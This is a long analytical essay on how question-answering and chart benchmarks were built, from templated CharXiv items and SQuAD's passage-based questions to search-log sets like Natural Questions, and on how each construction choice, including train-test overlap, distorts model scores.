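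CharXiv has 2,323 charts from scientific papers, and most of its questions come from templates. Each chart has four descriptive questions drawn from a pool of 19 templates, and one of the four is deliberately unanswerable. Each chart also has one reasoning question. To produce it, graduate students looked at ten examples that GPT-4V had generated, then chose one, changed one or wrote their own. The answer had to be short and unambiguous, and the question had to make sense without the caption or any knowledge of the field, both of which a reader of the paper would have.

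These choices affected how varied the questions were. *ChartMuseum* (2025), which introduced a benchmark with hand-written questions, reports that 50 questions sampled from CharXiv called for similar reasoning and differed mainly in the chart they were about. It attributes this to templates and model-generated variations on them. Only CharXiv's descriptive questions have fixed templates, but ten suggestions from the same model could easily have made the other questions, which the students wrote, less varied.

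*ChartQAPro* (2025), the broader successor to ChartQA, has 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, including conversational and hypothetical questions and some that can't be answered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.50% on ChartQA and 55.81% on ChartQAPro. Here too, both the charts and the questions changed, so the scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop. *ChartQAPro* describes its questions as human-written, but a later comparison by another team classes them as written jointly by the researchers and a vision-language model.

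### Questions from a person and from GPT-4.1

Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026), in *Beyond Single Plots*, compared human and machine questions about the same kind of material. Their benchmark, PolyChartQA, has 534 figures from computer science papers, each made up of several charts. People wrote 519 of the questions and GPT-4.1 wrote 2,175. Accuracy was up to 27.4 points lower on the human-written questions, and that is the number in the paper's abstract. The scores of the four strongest models, when told to reason step by step, put it in context:

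| Model | Human-written (%) | GPT-4.1's questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5 | 86.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.4 | 81.1 | 11.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 53.4 | 63.5 | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5 | 74.7 | 8.2 |

The 27.4-point gap is for GPT-4.1, which was answering questions it had written itself, along with their reference answers. A researcher checked all 4,308 pairs and discarded about half for failing criteria that included correctness. GPT-4.1 had therefore already answered nearly all the remaining questions correctly. The other models did not have this advantage, so their gaps of 8 to 12 points are a better estimate of the difference between the two sets.

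Even that difference may come partly from the mix of questions rather than from who wrote them. Models did best on "structural" questions, about things like colours and labels, and worst on those that required reading off a value. Structural questions make up 35% of the set written by GPT-4.1 and 17% of the human one, while value-reading questions make up 14% and 27%. For the three proprietary models, accuracy on the human questions was 20.5 to 35 points higher for structural questions than for value-reading ones. If accuracy on reasoning questions falls about halfway between, the different mix alone would produce a gap of roughly 3 to 5.5 points between the two sets. That could be half of Claude's gap, but only a fifth of GPT-4.1's. The human set also has a larger share of hard questions (11% against 5%), though a smaller share of medium ones.

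The human-written questions also have a weakness. One graduate student wrote them all and two colleagues checked them, so they reflect the habits of a single computer scientist who knew what the benchmark was for. Another author might have written easier or harder questions.

Efat and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They took 365 questions from another benchmark and removed phrases such as "first chart" that told the model where to look. They asked each question twice, once with only the relevant chart and once with that chart merged into an image with others. The three proprietary models scored 27 to 37 points lower on the merged images, although the questions and answers were the same. Having to find the right chart therefore hurt these models more than switching from GPT-4.1's questions to a person's. Readers and systems often have to find the right chart in ordinary documents.

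### Scores in 2026

The benchmarks that replaced the template sets have themselves become much easier for current models. Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026), in *Chartography*, collected the best scores as of July 2026. The earlier figures in this table are the best or most prominent results from around the time of each release:

| Benchmark | Around release (%) | Best by July 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
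| ChartQA (2022) | 52 | about 90 |
| CharXiv (2024), reasoning questions | 47 | 93 |
| ChartMuseum (2025) | about 63 | 86 |
| ChartQAPro (2025) | 56 | 72 |
| Chartography (2026) | 45 | 45 |

The July score for CharXiv is presumably also for the reasoning questions, on which people scored 80.5%. On ChartQA, two workers gave the same answer to 78.55% of a sample of questions, even after allowing for typing errors and differences in wording. Models that score 90% therefore match the reference answers more often than two workers matched each other. Garre and colleagues trace many of the remaining errors on the older benchmarks to faulty reference answers. Stronger models have come out since July, so the current best scores are probably higher.

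Chartography was meant to be harder and closer to professional work. Each of its 100 tasks was written by someone who works in the relevant field and checked by three other experts. One asks, "What height corresponds to the 50th percentile for a four-year-old girl?", with a standard growth chart as evidence. A nurse or a parent might ask this, and it is much more realistic than a question about Medium Seafoam.

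Thirty configurations of 18 models attempted each task 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 45.0%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 35.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 34.8%. The weakest model scored 9.0%. Most failures came from misreading the picture. On the growth chart, one model followed the correct curve but read 101.5 centimetres, outside the accepted range of 100 to 101. Giving models more time to reason helped in 11 of 12 cases, by a median of 4.5 points, but a model that had misread a value often kept reasoning from the wrong number.

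Models made some errors because they didn't know how professionals use a chart. In one task, they had to find how wide a layer of protective rock should be below a drainage pipe, given a flow too small to appear on the pipe's curve. Engineers use the lowest point of the curve in such cases, which gives 26 feet plus the pipe's 4-foot diameter, or 30 feet. Many models extended the curve instead, including one that made up a formula and answered 44 feet. CharXiv would not have exposed this kind of mistake because its questions require no specialist knowledge.

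The 45.0% is still a poor forecast of how often a professional would get a wrong answer. The researchers ran candidate tasks on leading models and kept a task only if at least one model clearly failed it. If the experts had written 400 tasks and every model had solved the same 300, the screen would have left 100. A model that scored 45% on those would have solved 345 of the original 400, or 86%. These task counts are invented. The real calculation requires the number of tasks that the screen removed, which Garre and colleagues don't give.

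The conditions were also stricter than in ordinary use. Models could not zoom in, crop the image or run code, and they got no credit for a partly correct answer. Surge AI, the company behind Chartography, sells data written by experts, so it benefits when models fail at such tasks, but it has released the tasks, images and code so that others can check the results. Most of the charts are real, with 81 of the 100 taken from online sources such as the US standards institute NIST.

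### Generated charts as a diagnostic tool

Generated charts are still used, and there is a good case for using them to find out why a model fails. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to make several versions of the same chart that differ only in the legend. Reordering the legend entries should leave the answer unchanged, while swapping the colours of two lines in the legend should change the answer to a question about one of them. The models were considerably better at keeping their answers when the entries were reordered than at changing them when the colours were swapped, so some of their correct answers on ordinary charts probably don't depend on reading the legend properly.

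This test can't be run on published charts, because each comes in only one version. LegendBench also includes a fourth group of questions that a model should decline because the legend is hidden or contradictory. FigureQA's yes-or-no format didn't allow such questions. Like CLEVR, LegendBench is a tool for locating faults, and its scores don't estimate how well a model would do on a newspaper's chart.

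### Questions that still have no place

All these benchmarks favour questions with one short, checkable answer. Hoque and colleagues distinguish factual questions, such as which country has the highest GDP, from open-ended ones, such as why the country with the highest GDP changed in 2016. All 18 systems and datasets in their 2022 comparison handled factual questions but not open-ended ones. They also found no chart question answering system that supported maps, and few that supported dashboards.

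Coverage has improved since then. ChartQAPro includes dashboards, Chartography includes contour maps, and Zhang and colleagues list newer datasets, such as OpenCQA, that accept longer answers. But CharXiv requires an unambiguous answer, and Chartography excludes open-ended questions because they caused grading problems in pilot rounds. One of the most natural questions about a chart is why a line suddenly drops, and the answer usually lies outside the chart.

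## Questions written by paid annotators

Human authorship alone doesn't make a question realistic. People wrote the ChartQA question about the rightmost light blue bar, for example. Paid annotators don't need the answers to their questions, so what they ask depends on what they can see while writing, whether they already know the answer, and what the instructions tell them to aim for. Benchmark builders control these conditions, and several have changed them on purpose.

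### With the passage in view

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and divided them into paragraphs. The researchers paid crowd workers $9 an hour and asked them to spend about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the shortest piece of text that answered each one. This produced 107,785 questions, far more than any earlier hand-written set of the kind.

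The builders expected workers to copy from the paragraph and tried to prevent it. They asked for questions in the workers' own words, repeated this request with every paragraph, and disabled copying and pasting. When they examined 192 questions by hand, all differed from the paragraph in vocabulary or sentence structure.

Someone who has just read a paragraph tends to reuse its words when writing a question about it. This is usually measured by lexical overlap, the share of a question's words that also occur in the text holding its answer. For example, one SQuAD paragraph explains that precipitation forms as small droplets merge through "collision with other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". An annotator used this sentence to write the question "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" Five of the question's eleven words (droplets, with, ice, crystals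 and precipitation) occur in the sentence, an overlap of 45%. Two more, "collide" and "form", appear as "collision" and "forms".

Someone who hadn't read the paragraph might type "where does rain come from". The answer is still a cloud, but only one of the question's five words, "rain", appears in the paragraph. That word also appears in a great many other Wikipedia articles, while few mention droplets, ice crystals and precipitation together.

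Seeing the passage also affects which questions workers think of. Another question about this paragraph lists drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, and asks for one more main form of precipitation (graupel, or soft hail). Someone who wanted to learn the forms of precipitation would more likely ask for the whole list.

The overlap made part of the task easy for machines. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model that relied heavily on shared words and grammatical patterns. It picked out the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time, but got the exact answer right only about 40% of the time.

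### When the system has to find the passage

Overlap should matter even more when the system has to find the passage itself. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) tested this in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They took five sets of questions, discarded any accompanying passages, and compared two ways of searching all of English Wikipedia, which they split into about 13 million blocks of text.

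The first was BM25, a standard keyword method. It ranks a block higher the more of the question's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. The second was a learned retriever, which turns the question and each block into lists of 128 numbers and ranks the blocks by how well their lists match the question's. Lee and colleagues first trained it to pick out the passage a given sentence had come from. In 90% of cases they deleted the sentence from the passage, so the retriever had to learn which texts belong together even when they share few words.

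The same kind of reading model then extracted an answer from the blocks each method found. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

| Question set | Source of the questions | Did the writer know the answer? | Keyword search | Learned retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | Google's suggested searches | No | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | Search engine logs and similar sources | No | 21.3 | 30.1 |
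| Natural Questions | Google queries | No | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia collections on the web | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Workers reading the passage | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 |

The learned retriever scored 7 to 19 points higher than keyword search on the three datasets whose question writers didn't know the answer, and lower on the other two. A developer who tested only on SQuAD would have chosen keyword search, which performed worse on people's real queries.

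For the query "how many senators per state in the us", keyword search retrieved a passage about the state senate of Georgia, which shares several words with the query, and the system wrongly answered 56. The learned retriever found a passage about the US Senate that gave the right answer, two.

The 13-point loss on SQuAD probably overstates the effect of wording. When Lee and colleagues also tested on questions held out from SQuAD's training portion, the learned retriever trailed by only 1.6 points. They attribute the difference to the small number of articles used to create SQuAD. The held-out questions are about the same articles as the training questions, while the test questions are about different ones, so a retriever that had learned to favour the training articles would do badly on the test.

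The TriviaQA result doesn't have this problem. The question writers knew the answers but did not work from a given passage, and keyword search scored only 2 points higher. Even so, the questions contain hints that a person seeking the answer would leave out. One asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood and adds that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

Another experiment supports the explanation based on wording. Lee and colleagues trained a version of the retriever without ever deleting the sentence from its passage, which resembles learning from questions written with the text in view. On Natural Questions, it did about 6 points worse than the normal version and almost exactly as well as keyword search. A version trained with the sentence always deleted did nearly 10 points worse than the normal one, so matching words also helps with real queries.

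### Hiding the answer from the writer

If seeing the answer distorts the questions annotators write, a benchmark builder can hide it from them. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) paired crowd workers as "student" and "teacher." The student saw the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article and the heading of one section, such as "Origin & History" for Daffy Duck, and asked questions to learn as much as possible about the section's hidden text. The teacher, who could read the whole section, replied by selecting a piece of it or marking the question as having no answer. The pairs produced 13,594 conversations with 98,407 questions.

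These questions looked quite different from SQuAD's:

- They averaged 6.5 words, compared with 11 in SQuAD. The students had no text to paraphrase and could write "he" or "it" for something already mentioned.
- The answers averaged about 15 words, compared with 3.
- About 20% of the questions had no answer in the section.
- In a sample of 100 questions, 54% did not ask for a simple fact. One was "What was her childhood like?"
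- In the same sample, 86% made sense only with the article or the earlier conversation in mind.

Matching the question to similar text no longer worked on QuAC. A program that returned the sentence most similar to the question had an F1 of 20.8, below the 22.5 for replying "no answer" every time. A reading system that scored within 6 points of people on SQuAD was about 20 points below them on QuAC. Hiding the text from the question writers accounts for only part of that gap, because QuAC also requires a system to follow a conversation. The same system scored 50.2 when it ignored the earlier turns and 60.1 when it used the last two.

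QuAC's students didn't know the answers to their questions, but they also had no particular reason to want them. Choi and colleagues chose the articles, which were all about people and mostly about entertainers. They paid per turn, at a rate that rose as a conversation went on, which gave students a reason to keep asking. About 11% of the sampled questions were of the "anything else?" kind. Students whose questions went unanswered often resorted to asking whether there was anything interesting in the article, whereas someone with a real need would more likely look elsewhere.

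For *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) showed each writer the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that the text did not answer and that the writer wanted answered. The question could be only loosely related to the text, so a writer who saw "Apple is a fruit" might ask "What disease did Steve Jobs die of?" The researchers then took the top Wikipedia article in the same language from a Google search, and annotators marked the answer in it or recorded that it had none.

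Annotators wrote about 204,000 questions in 11 languages, including Finnish and Telugu. They worked directly in each language because translated questions tend to keep the word order and concerns of the original. One Bengali annotator asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that an English set would be unlikely to mention.

Clark and colleagues counted the words that each question shared with the 200 characters of text around its answer, ignoring the 100 most frequent words. English questions in TyDi QA shared 0.38 words on average. Those in XQuAD, a set made by translating part of SQuAD, shared 1.52, four times as many. In Russian, the averages were 0.16 for TyDi QA and 1.13 for XQuAD.

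The types of question changed too. In SQuAD, 51% of questions use "what" and fewer than 1% can be answered with yes or no, compared with 30% and 10% in the English part of TyDi QA. Annotators who write questions while looking at a passage need an answer they can highlight in it, which rules out yes or no.

Many TyDi QA questions also have no answer in the article. Annotators found an answering passage for 76% of Arabic questions, 50% of English ones and 24% of Swahili ones. These differences probably reflect Wikipedia's coverage in each language as much as how people ask questions.

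Clark and colleagues tested whether SQuAD prepares a system for such questions. They trained one copy of a multilingual version of BERT on SQuAD's English questions and another on TyDi QA, then gave both the right passage for each TyDi QA question. Across the languages other than English, the SQuAD-trained copy had an average F1 of 56.4 and the other copy 79.0. They conclude that SQuAD's style of question has very limited value for training. The English scores give this little support. The two copies scored 73.4 and 76.8 in English, a gap of only 3.4 points, so most of the large gap in the other languages probably comes from training the first copy only in English.

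This fits the retrieval results. Once a system has the right passage, it matters much less whether the question's writer had seen it. The difference is larger in finding the passage and in noticing when there isn't one.

TyDi QA still doesn't record questions that people had before they were paid to ask. In a sample of 100, every question shared one or two words with the text its writer had seen, usually a name or a topic. Clark and colleagues also discouraged annotators from asking for opinions. Their method comes closer to capturing curiosity than SQuAD's does, but it would miss practical questions, such as those of someone trying to fix a boiler.

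### With the database in view

Questions about databases raise the same issue, with column names in place of the passage. For *Spider*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had 11 computer science students write and review 10,181 questions about 200 databases, which took about 1,000 hours. They used no templates because they wanted natural questions. But the writers were proficient in SQL, the standard language for database queries, and could see every table and its contents. For each database, the writers' queries had to cover a list of SQL features, such as grouping, sorting and combining tables.

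The students also avoided questions that were vague or needed outside knowledge. They asked for the name of the class that the most students were taking, rather than "What is the most popular class at University X?", since popularity could mean ratings or enrolment. They left out a question about employees who "report to" John, because answering it requires knowing that the phrase refers to the manager column. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people do ask ambiguous questions of databases, and leave them to future work on systems that can request clarification.

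The resulting questions are fluent and grammatical, but de Vries and colleagues found that some were fairly literal translations of the SQL. In one, the annotator asked for the names of customers who bought the product "food" at least once, whereas a shop manager would more likely ask who buys food.

*Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) reports that 39.2% of the questions in Spider's development set named every column that the query had to compare with a value. In eight older datasets, the figure ranged from 0% to 11.4%.

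A system that got 69.0% on Spider got between 0.5% and 41.6% on those older sets. The drop can't be attributed to wording, because many of the older sets also require kinds of query that Spider doesn't contain. GeoQuery's questions name the columns less often than those of another set, Academic, yet the system did five times better on GeoQuery.

Deng and colleagues selected 508 of Spider's 1,034 development questions in which the query compares a column with a value or sorts by a column. Deng then rewrote the questions by hand to remove the column names, but left the correct queries unchanged. "How many pets have a greater weight than 10" became a question about pets "over 10 lbs", and the stadium with the highest "capacity" became the one that can hold the most people. In the new set, Spider-Realistic, only 1.8% of the questions name all the relevant columns.

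The next table shows the percentage of questions for which the system's query returned the right result. All four rows use RAT-SQL, a leading system at the time. It processed the questions with either BERT or STRUG, a model that Deng and colleagues had trained to link words in a sentence to columns in a table.

| Reading model | Database information available | Spider | Spider-Realistic | Difference |
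|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Table and column names | 69.8 | 52.4 | 17.4 |
| STRUG | Table and column names | 74.2 | 60.3 | 13.9 |
| BERT | Names and contents | 72.3 | 62.1 | 10.2 |
| STRUG | Names and contents | 74.9 | 65.3 | 9.6 |

Scores fell most when the system could see only the names. With the contents available, it had another way to find the right column. For example, if a question mentions history and "History" occurs in the department column, the system can connect them even if the question doesn't mention departments.

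However, the differences in the table don't isolate the effect of wording. The Spider scores cover all 1,034 questions, while the Spider-Realistic scores cover only the 508 with more complex queries, which were probably harder already. If the BERT system with access to the contents had answered 82% of the other 526 questions correctly, its score on the 508 in their original wording would have been about 62%, and the rewriting would not have lowered its score. Scoring the systems on the original versions of the same 508 questions would show the effect of wording, but Deng and colleagues report original-wording scores only for the full set.

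Comparing systems gives better evidence. GRAPPA, a competing model, was trained partly on template questions with the column names filled in. On a stricter measure that compares the queries themselves, GRAPPA scored 73.4% on Spider and STRUG scored 72.7%. On Spider-Realistic, GRAPPA scored 59.3% and STRUG 62.2%. These margins are small for a test of 508 questions, but the direction is what one would expect if GRAPPA had learned to rely on the names.

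When asked for the names of tournaments with more than ten matches, the BERT system returned players' first names because the relevant column was called "tourney_name" rather than "tournament".

Spider-Realistic is more realistic only in that its questions avoid column names. A researcher who knew the database wrote the new wording, and the dataset still lacks the vague questions that the students left out. Both reading models date from 2020 or earlier. Current language models were trained on far more ways of referring to the same thing, so removing column names probably lowers their accuracy less.

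### With the picture in view and a machine to beat

VQA's workers could see the photograph they were asking about, and they had to stump an imaginary smart robot. According to the instructions, which de Vries and colleagues reproduce in full, the robot could already name and locate every object in the picture, recognise the scene, and identify people's expressions and poses, as well as objects' properties such as colour and texture.

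These abilities closely match what a blind person might want to know, such as what an object is, where it is and what colour it is. Workers who believed the instructions would have avoided these questions as too easy.

The questions in VizWiz come from blind people, who took photographs with their phones and spoke a question about each one. Many of these questions can't be answered, because the people asking could not see whether the picture contained the answer, much as QuAC's students could not see the section. A sighted worker never has to ask about an object that is out of the frame.

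According to de Vries and colleagues, blind people also rarely began questions with phrases such as "how many" or "is it", which narrow the possible answers. A question like "what is this?" could have almost any answer, including one outside the fixed list that VQA systems chose from. Models built for VQA struggled most when they had to read text.

VizWiz changed both the photographs and the questions. This hardly matters for an application meant for blind people, since its users would take the pictures too, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a model misunderstood the question or couldn't make out a blurred label.

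### Writing on behalf of somebody else

Some questions are hard to collect from the people who have them. Few people type a question into a search engine if answering it would require reading dozens of pages, and most conversations with chat assistants are private. For *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked crowd workers to write questions by imagining a person who would want the answers.

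Each worker received a short description of one of 28 personas, such as a history professor, an amateur chef or a theatre scholar, along with seven keywords and five sample questions. The researchers chose samples that would take a long time to answer, and took them from unrelated personas so that workers wouldn't simply reword them. Workers saw no answers or source texts, and had no templates to fill. Twenty-four workers wrote 1,851 questions at 90 cents each, and 1,315 remained after checking.

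One question in MoNaCo is, "Which Nobel Prize category has the fewest number of Asian-born recipients?" Another comes from someone who wants to cook a traditional Bulgarian meal for a girlfriend with allergies to eggs and dairy. Answering a MoNaCo question requires information from 43 Wikipedia pages on average.

No single worker could answer such questions reliably, so skilled workers first broke each one into steps. For the Nobel question, the steps might be to list the recipients in each category, find where each was born, and count those born in Asia. Other workers answered more than 90,000 of the resulting small questions, and a program combined the results. A writer could therefore ask a question without knowing how to answer it, which is rare among paid annotators.

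The best of 15 models tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 of 61.2 when answering from memory. Keyword search lowered the models' scores. GPT-4o scored 49.0 without documents, 37.3 with the top 20 results from BM25, and 58.7 with all the right pages. Stronger models have come out since, and Wolfson and colleagues did not test systems that search in several steps, which suit these questions better. About half of the reference answers will change over time.

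Wolfson and colleagues tested whether the questions seemed natural. They took 100 questions from MoNaCo and 100 from each of eight other benchmarks, and had 18 graduate students rate them without knowing their origin. For each question, the rater chose whether the most likely author was an expert, a regular user or a rule-based computer program, and estimated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the asker already knew the answer.

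The second rating is close to the distinction between information-seeking and probing questions. Another benchmark includes the question "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?" Someone would probably want to know this only if they had the film's credits in front of them.

On both ratings, MoNaCo came out close to the four sets that Wolfson and colleagues classed as natural, and well away from the four whose questions machines had partly generated. But the detailed results are less flattering:

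| Likeliest author | MoNaCo | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 49% | 13% |
| Regular user | 31% | 80% |
| Computer program | 20% | 7% |

Raters thought a program had written one in five MoNaCo questions, although people wrote all of them. They attributed about half to experts, which is unsurprising because the personas included professors and political scientists. The questions may therefore pass for those of a researcher with hours to spend, but they don't resemble what most people ask.

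The study was also small. Each student rated 50 questions, which works out to one rater per question, so there is no way to tell how often two raters would have agreed. With 100 questions from each benchmark, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

The choice of comparison sets also helped MoNaCo look natural. Wolfson and colleagues counted DROP as a natural set because people had written its questions. Clark and colleagues had grouped it with benchmarks that test knowledge, and described it as biased towards questions that models find hard. Since all 18 raters studied language processing or data management, some may have recognised the style of well-known benchmarks even without labels.

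## Questions taken from search logs

Benchmarks built from search logs use questions that nobody was paid to write, so their wording is realistic. The questions are much less representative of what people want to know, because builders first discard most of the raw log, including its many fragments and attempts to reach a particular website.

### How a query became a Natural Question

Kwiatkowski and colleagues started with queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short period, and sampled those that fitted at least one of five patterns. Two patterns cover queries that open with "who", "when" or "where" and a suitable verb, such as "where does the nature conservancy get its funding". A third covers queries that name several things and also contain a verb, adjective, adverb or determiner. The last two cover queries with a noun that stands for a category,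 including phrases without a question word, such as "american comedian on have i got news for you". Kwiatkowski and colleagues checked by hand and found that the patterns accept most real questions of this length, except those beginning with "how to".

The length rule changes the sample far more than the patterns do. In the MSN log, an eight-word minimum would have removed at least nine queries in ten. Kwiatkowski and colleagues preferred long queries because they are more complex and make a harder test. *When is a query a question* (2010) reports that 0.7% of logged queries began with a question word, so even a rule requiring only that would have removed nearly all of them.

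Requiring a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results excludes questions an encyclopedia can't help with, presumably including most questions about opening hours, prices and faulty appliances.

The query "who played will on as the world turns" is about a soap opera character. It fits a pattern because it has eight words and a verb directly follows "who". The search returned a Wikipedia page on the character, and the annotator marked a paragraph that names the actor, Jesse Soffer.

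Natural Questions keeps only search queries of at least eight words, which excludes some simple questions. *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) notes that people looking for Barack Obama's age may type "barack obama age", which has only three words. The full question, "what is the age of barack obama", has seven and is also excluded, although the answer is easy to find on Wikipedia. A follow-up such as "and how old is his wife" would also be too short.

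### What the annotators did

About 50 annotators worked on the set and spent an average of 80 seconds on each question. An annotator first judged the question before seeing the article, and marked it "bad" if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a clearly false assumption, or a request for an opinion. For good questions, the annotator marked a long answer, which was the earliest paragraph, table or list that contained everything needed, and a short answer within it if there was one.

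| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, no answer marked | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and a short answer | 35% |
| Long answer and a yes or no | 1% |

The 37% labelled "no answer" includes questions that the article does answer, but only in pieces spread over several paragraphs. The label also covers unintelligible questions and questions whose answer is missing from the article, and a system gets credit for returning no answer in all three cases.

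Many researchers use an "open" version of the set, in which a system must answer from memory or a search, without being given the article. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) explains that this version leaves out unanswerable questions and long answers because a system could hardly predict either without the article. It also leaves out short answers of more than five tokens (words or parts of words). Systems tested on the open version therefore don't have to recognize when a question can't be answered, which is one of the main difficulties in the original.

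### How often they agreed

Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate each of 302 questions. For "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", the annotators gave 11 different short answers, all correct. Fourteen people marked some part of "to the lungs", six wanted a more precise phrase, and five thought no short answer was suitable. Across the sample, the most popular long answer accounted for 83% of the long answers marked, and the most popular short answer accounted for 64% of the short answers.

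This variation limits the score anyone can reach. A single annotator, scored against five others as a system would be, had an F1 of 73.4 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones. Pooling 20 annotators and taking their most common answer raised these scores to 87.2 and 75.7, which the builders treat as the upper bound. A system can therefore beat a single person by learning what annotators usually mark, without understanding the articles any better.

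Early systems scored far below the ceiling. *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019) reported gaps of 22.5 points on long answers and 23 on short ones. According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, a system in 2020 came within 2.6 points on long answers when it was told whether there was an answer and, if so, what type. Most of the remaining difficulty was in deciding whether the article contained an answer, which annotators also often disagreed about.

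### Bing queries and search-box suggestions

MS MARCO uses the log of a different search engine, and WebQuestions (2013) uses the suggestions that Google offers while somebody types.

| | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Google queries | Bing queries | Google's suggested searches |
| Rule for keeping a question | Eight or more words, several users, a question-like pattern, a Wikipedia page in the top five | A classifier judged that the user wanted a specific answer | A question word, exactly one named entity, and two workers who gave the same answer |
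| Evidence | One Wikipedia article | About ten passages found by Bing | The entity's page in Freebase, a database of facts |
| Answer | Marked in the article | Written by an editor | Chosen from the page |
| Questions | 323,045 | 1,010,916 | 5,810 |

MS MARCO's looser rules allow messier questions, such as "tablespoon in cup", and 27.83% of its questions contain none of the common question words. It also includes personal questions, such as "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", which is about student aid in Ontario. Its builders classified just over half of the questions as asking for a description rather than a name, place or number.

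MS MARCO's editors wrote answers in their own words, which suits such questions but makes scoring harder. Kwiatkowski and colleagues criticize the dataset's builders for publishing no measure of annotator agreement. They add that systems already outscored people on a word-overlap measure on DuReader, a similar Chinese dataset, which reflects the measure's flaws more than the systems' ability. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) found that 67.2% of queries in an early release of MS MARCO still had answers that could be copied from the supplied documents.

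Bing also chose the passages that MS MARCO's editors worked from, so a question it handled badly was more likely to end up with no answer. The relevance labels in MS MARCO's separate passage-ranking task are incomplete because editors marked the passages they used but didn't have to mark every useful one. A system that ranks a useful but unmarked passage first gets no credit for it.

To build WebQuestions, a program started from "Where was Barack Obama born?", deleted part of the question, and collected Google's suggestions for completing the rest. It repeated this with each new question until it had visited a million. Workers received 100,000 of them and had to answer from Freebase. At least two workers agreed on the answer for only 6,642. When asked what James Madison is most famous for, workers chose "President of the United States" because the Freebase page didn't list writing the Bill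 of Rights.

*GooAQ* (2021) applied the same idea on a larger scale and collected more than five million questions in six months. It removed questions shorter than five tokens because they were often incomplete. Because suggestions reflect what many people search for, this method misses information needs that only a few people have, as does the several-users rule in Natural Questions.

### Why popular questions repeat, and what that does to a score

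When many people want the same fact, a search log will contain their question in slightly different words. Kwiatkowski and colleagues removed exact duplicates and then divided the questions at random into training and test portions, so rewordings of the same question can appear in both. They found that 79% of the Wikipedia pages in the development portion also appeared in training, which hints at this overlap.

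Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often test questions repeat training questions in the open version of Natural Questions, which has 91,535 questions, or 29% of those that Google released with labels. For 1,000 test questions, they searched for paraphrases among training questions with similar answers and found one for 32.5%. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" matches the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

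Some other test questions were new, but their answers also appeared in the training data. Lewis and colleagues scored seven systems on each group separately. The table shows the percentage of answers on Natural Questions that exactly matched a reference answer.

| System | All questions | Question seen in training | Only the answer seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Searches Wikipedia* | | | | |
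| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| *Answers from memory* | | | | |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| *Copies the answer to the most similar training question* | | | | |
| Learned similarity | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Keyword similarity | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

BART, a language model fine-tuned on the training questions, did no better overall than a program that found the most similar training question and repeated its answer.

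Repetition also hides differences between systems. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test, and RAG scores 70.7 on them, so they supply roughly 23 of its 44.5 points. They supply about 25 of T5's 36.6. On the remaining questions, RAG would score about 32 and T5 about 17, which would widen the gap between them from about 8 points to 15. FiD and RAG score about the same on repeated questions, but FiD leads by almost 10 points when neither the question nor the answer appears in the training data.

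Memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in the training data, so the "neither seen" group contains many rarer answers that would be hard in any case.

Overlap between training and test questions also occurs in benchmarks that don't come from search logs. The training set contained paraphrases of 27.5% of the test questions in WebQuestions and 33.6% of those in TriviaQA, which comes from quiz websites. Quiz writers also return to the same facts. Any set that favours popular subjects and divides its questions at random will have some of this overlap.

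The repetition is arguably realistic, since search engines receive the same questions day after day, and a system that remembers the answers to popular questions is useful to the people who ask them. The overall score then reflects how well a system serves those people, while the last column is more relevant to someone with an unusual question.

### Correct answers that are not in the key

Annotators recorded the answers they found on one page, and other correct answers count as wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people judge 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from the open version. For a question about Beijing's previous name, the reference answer is "Peking", so "Jicheng", an older name, scored zero.

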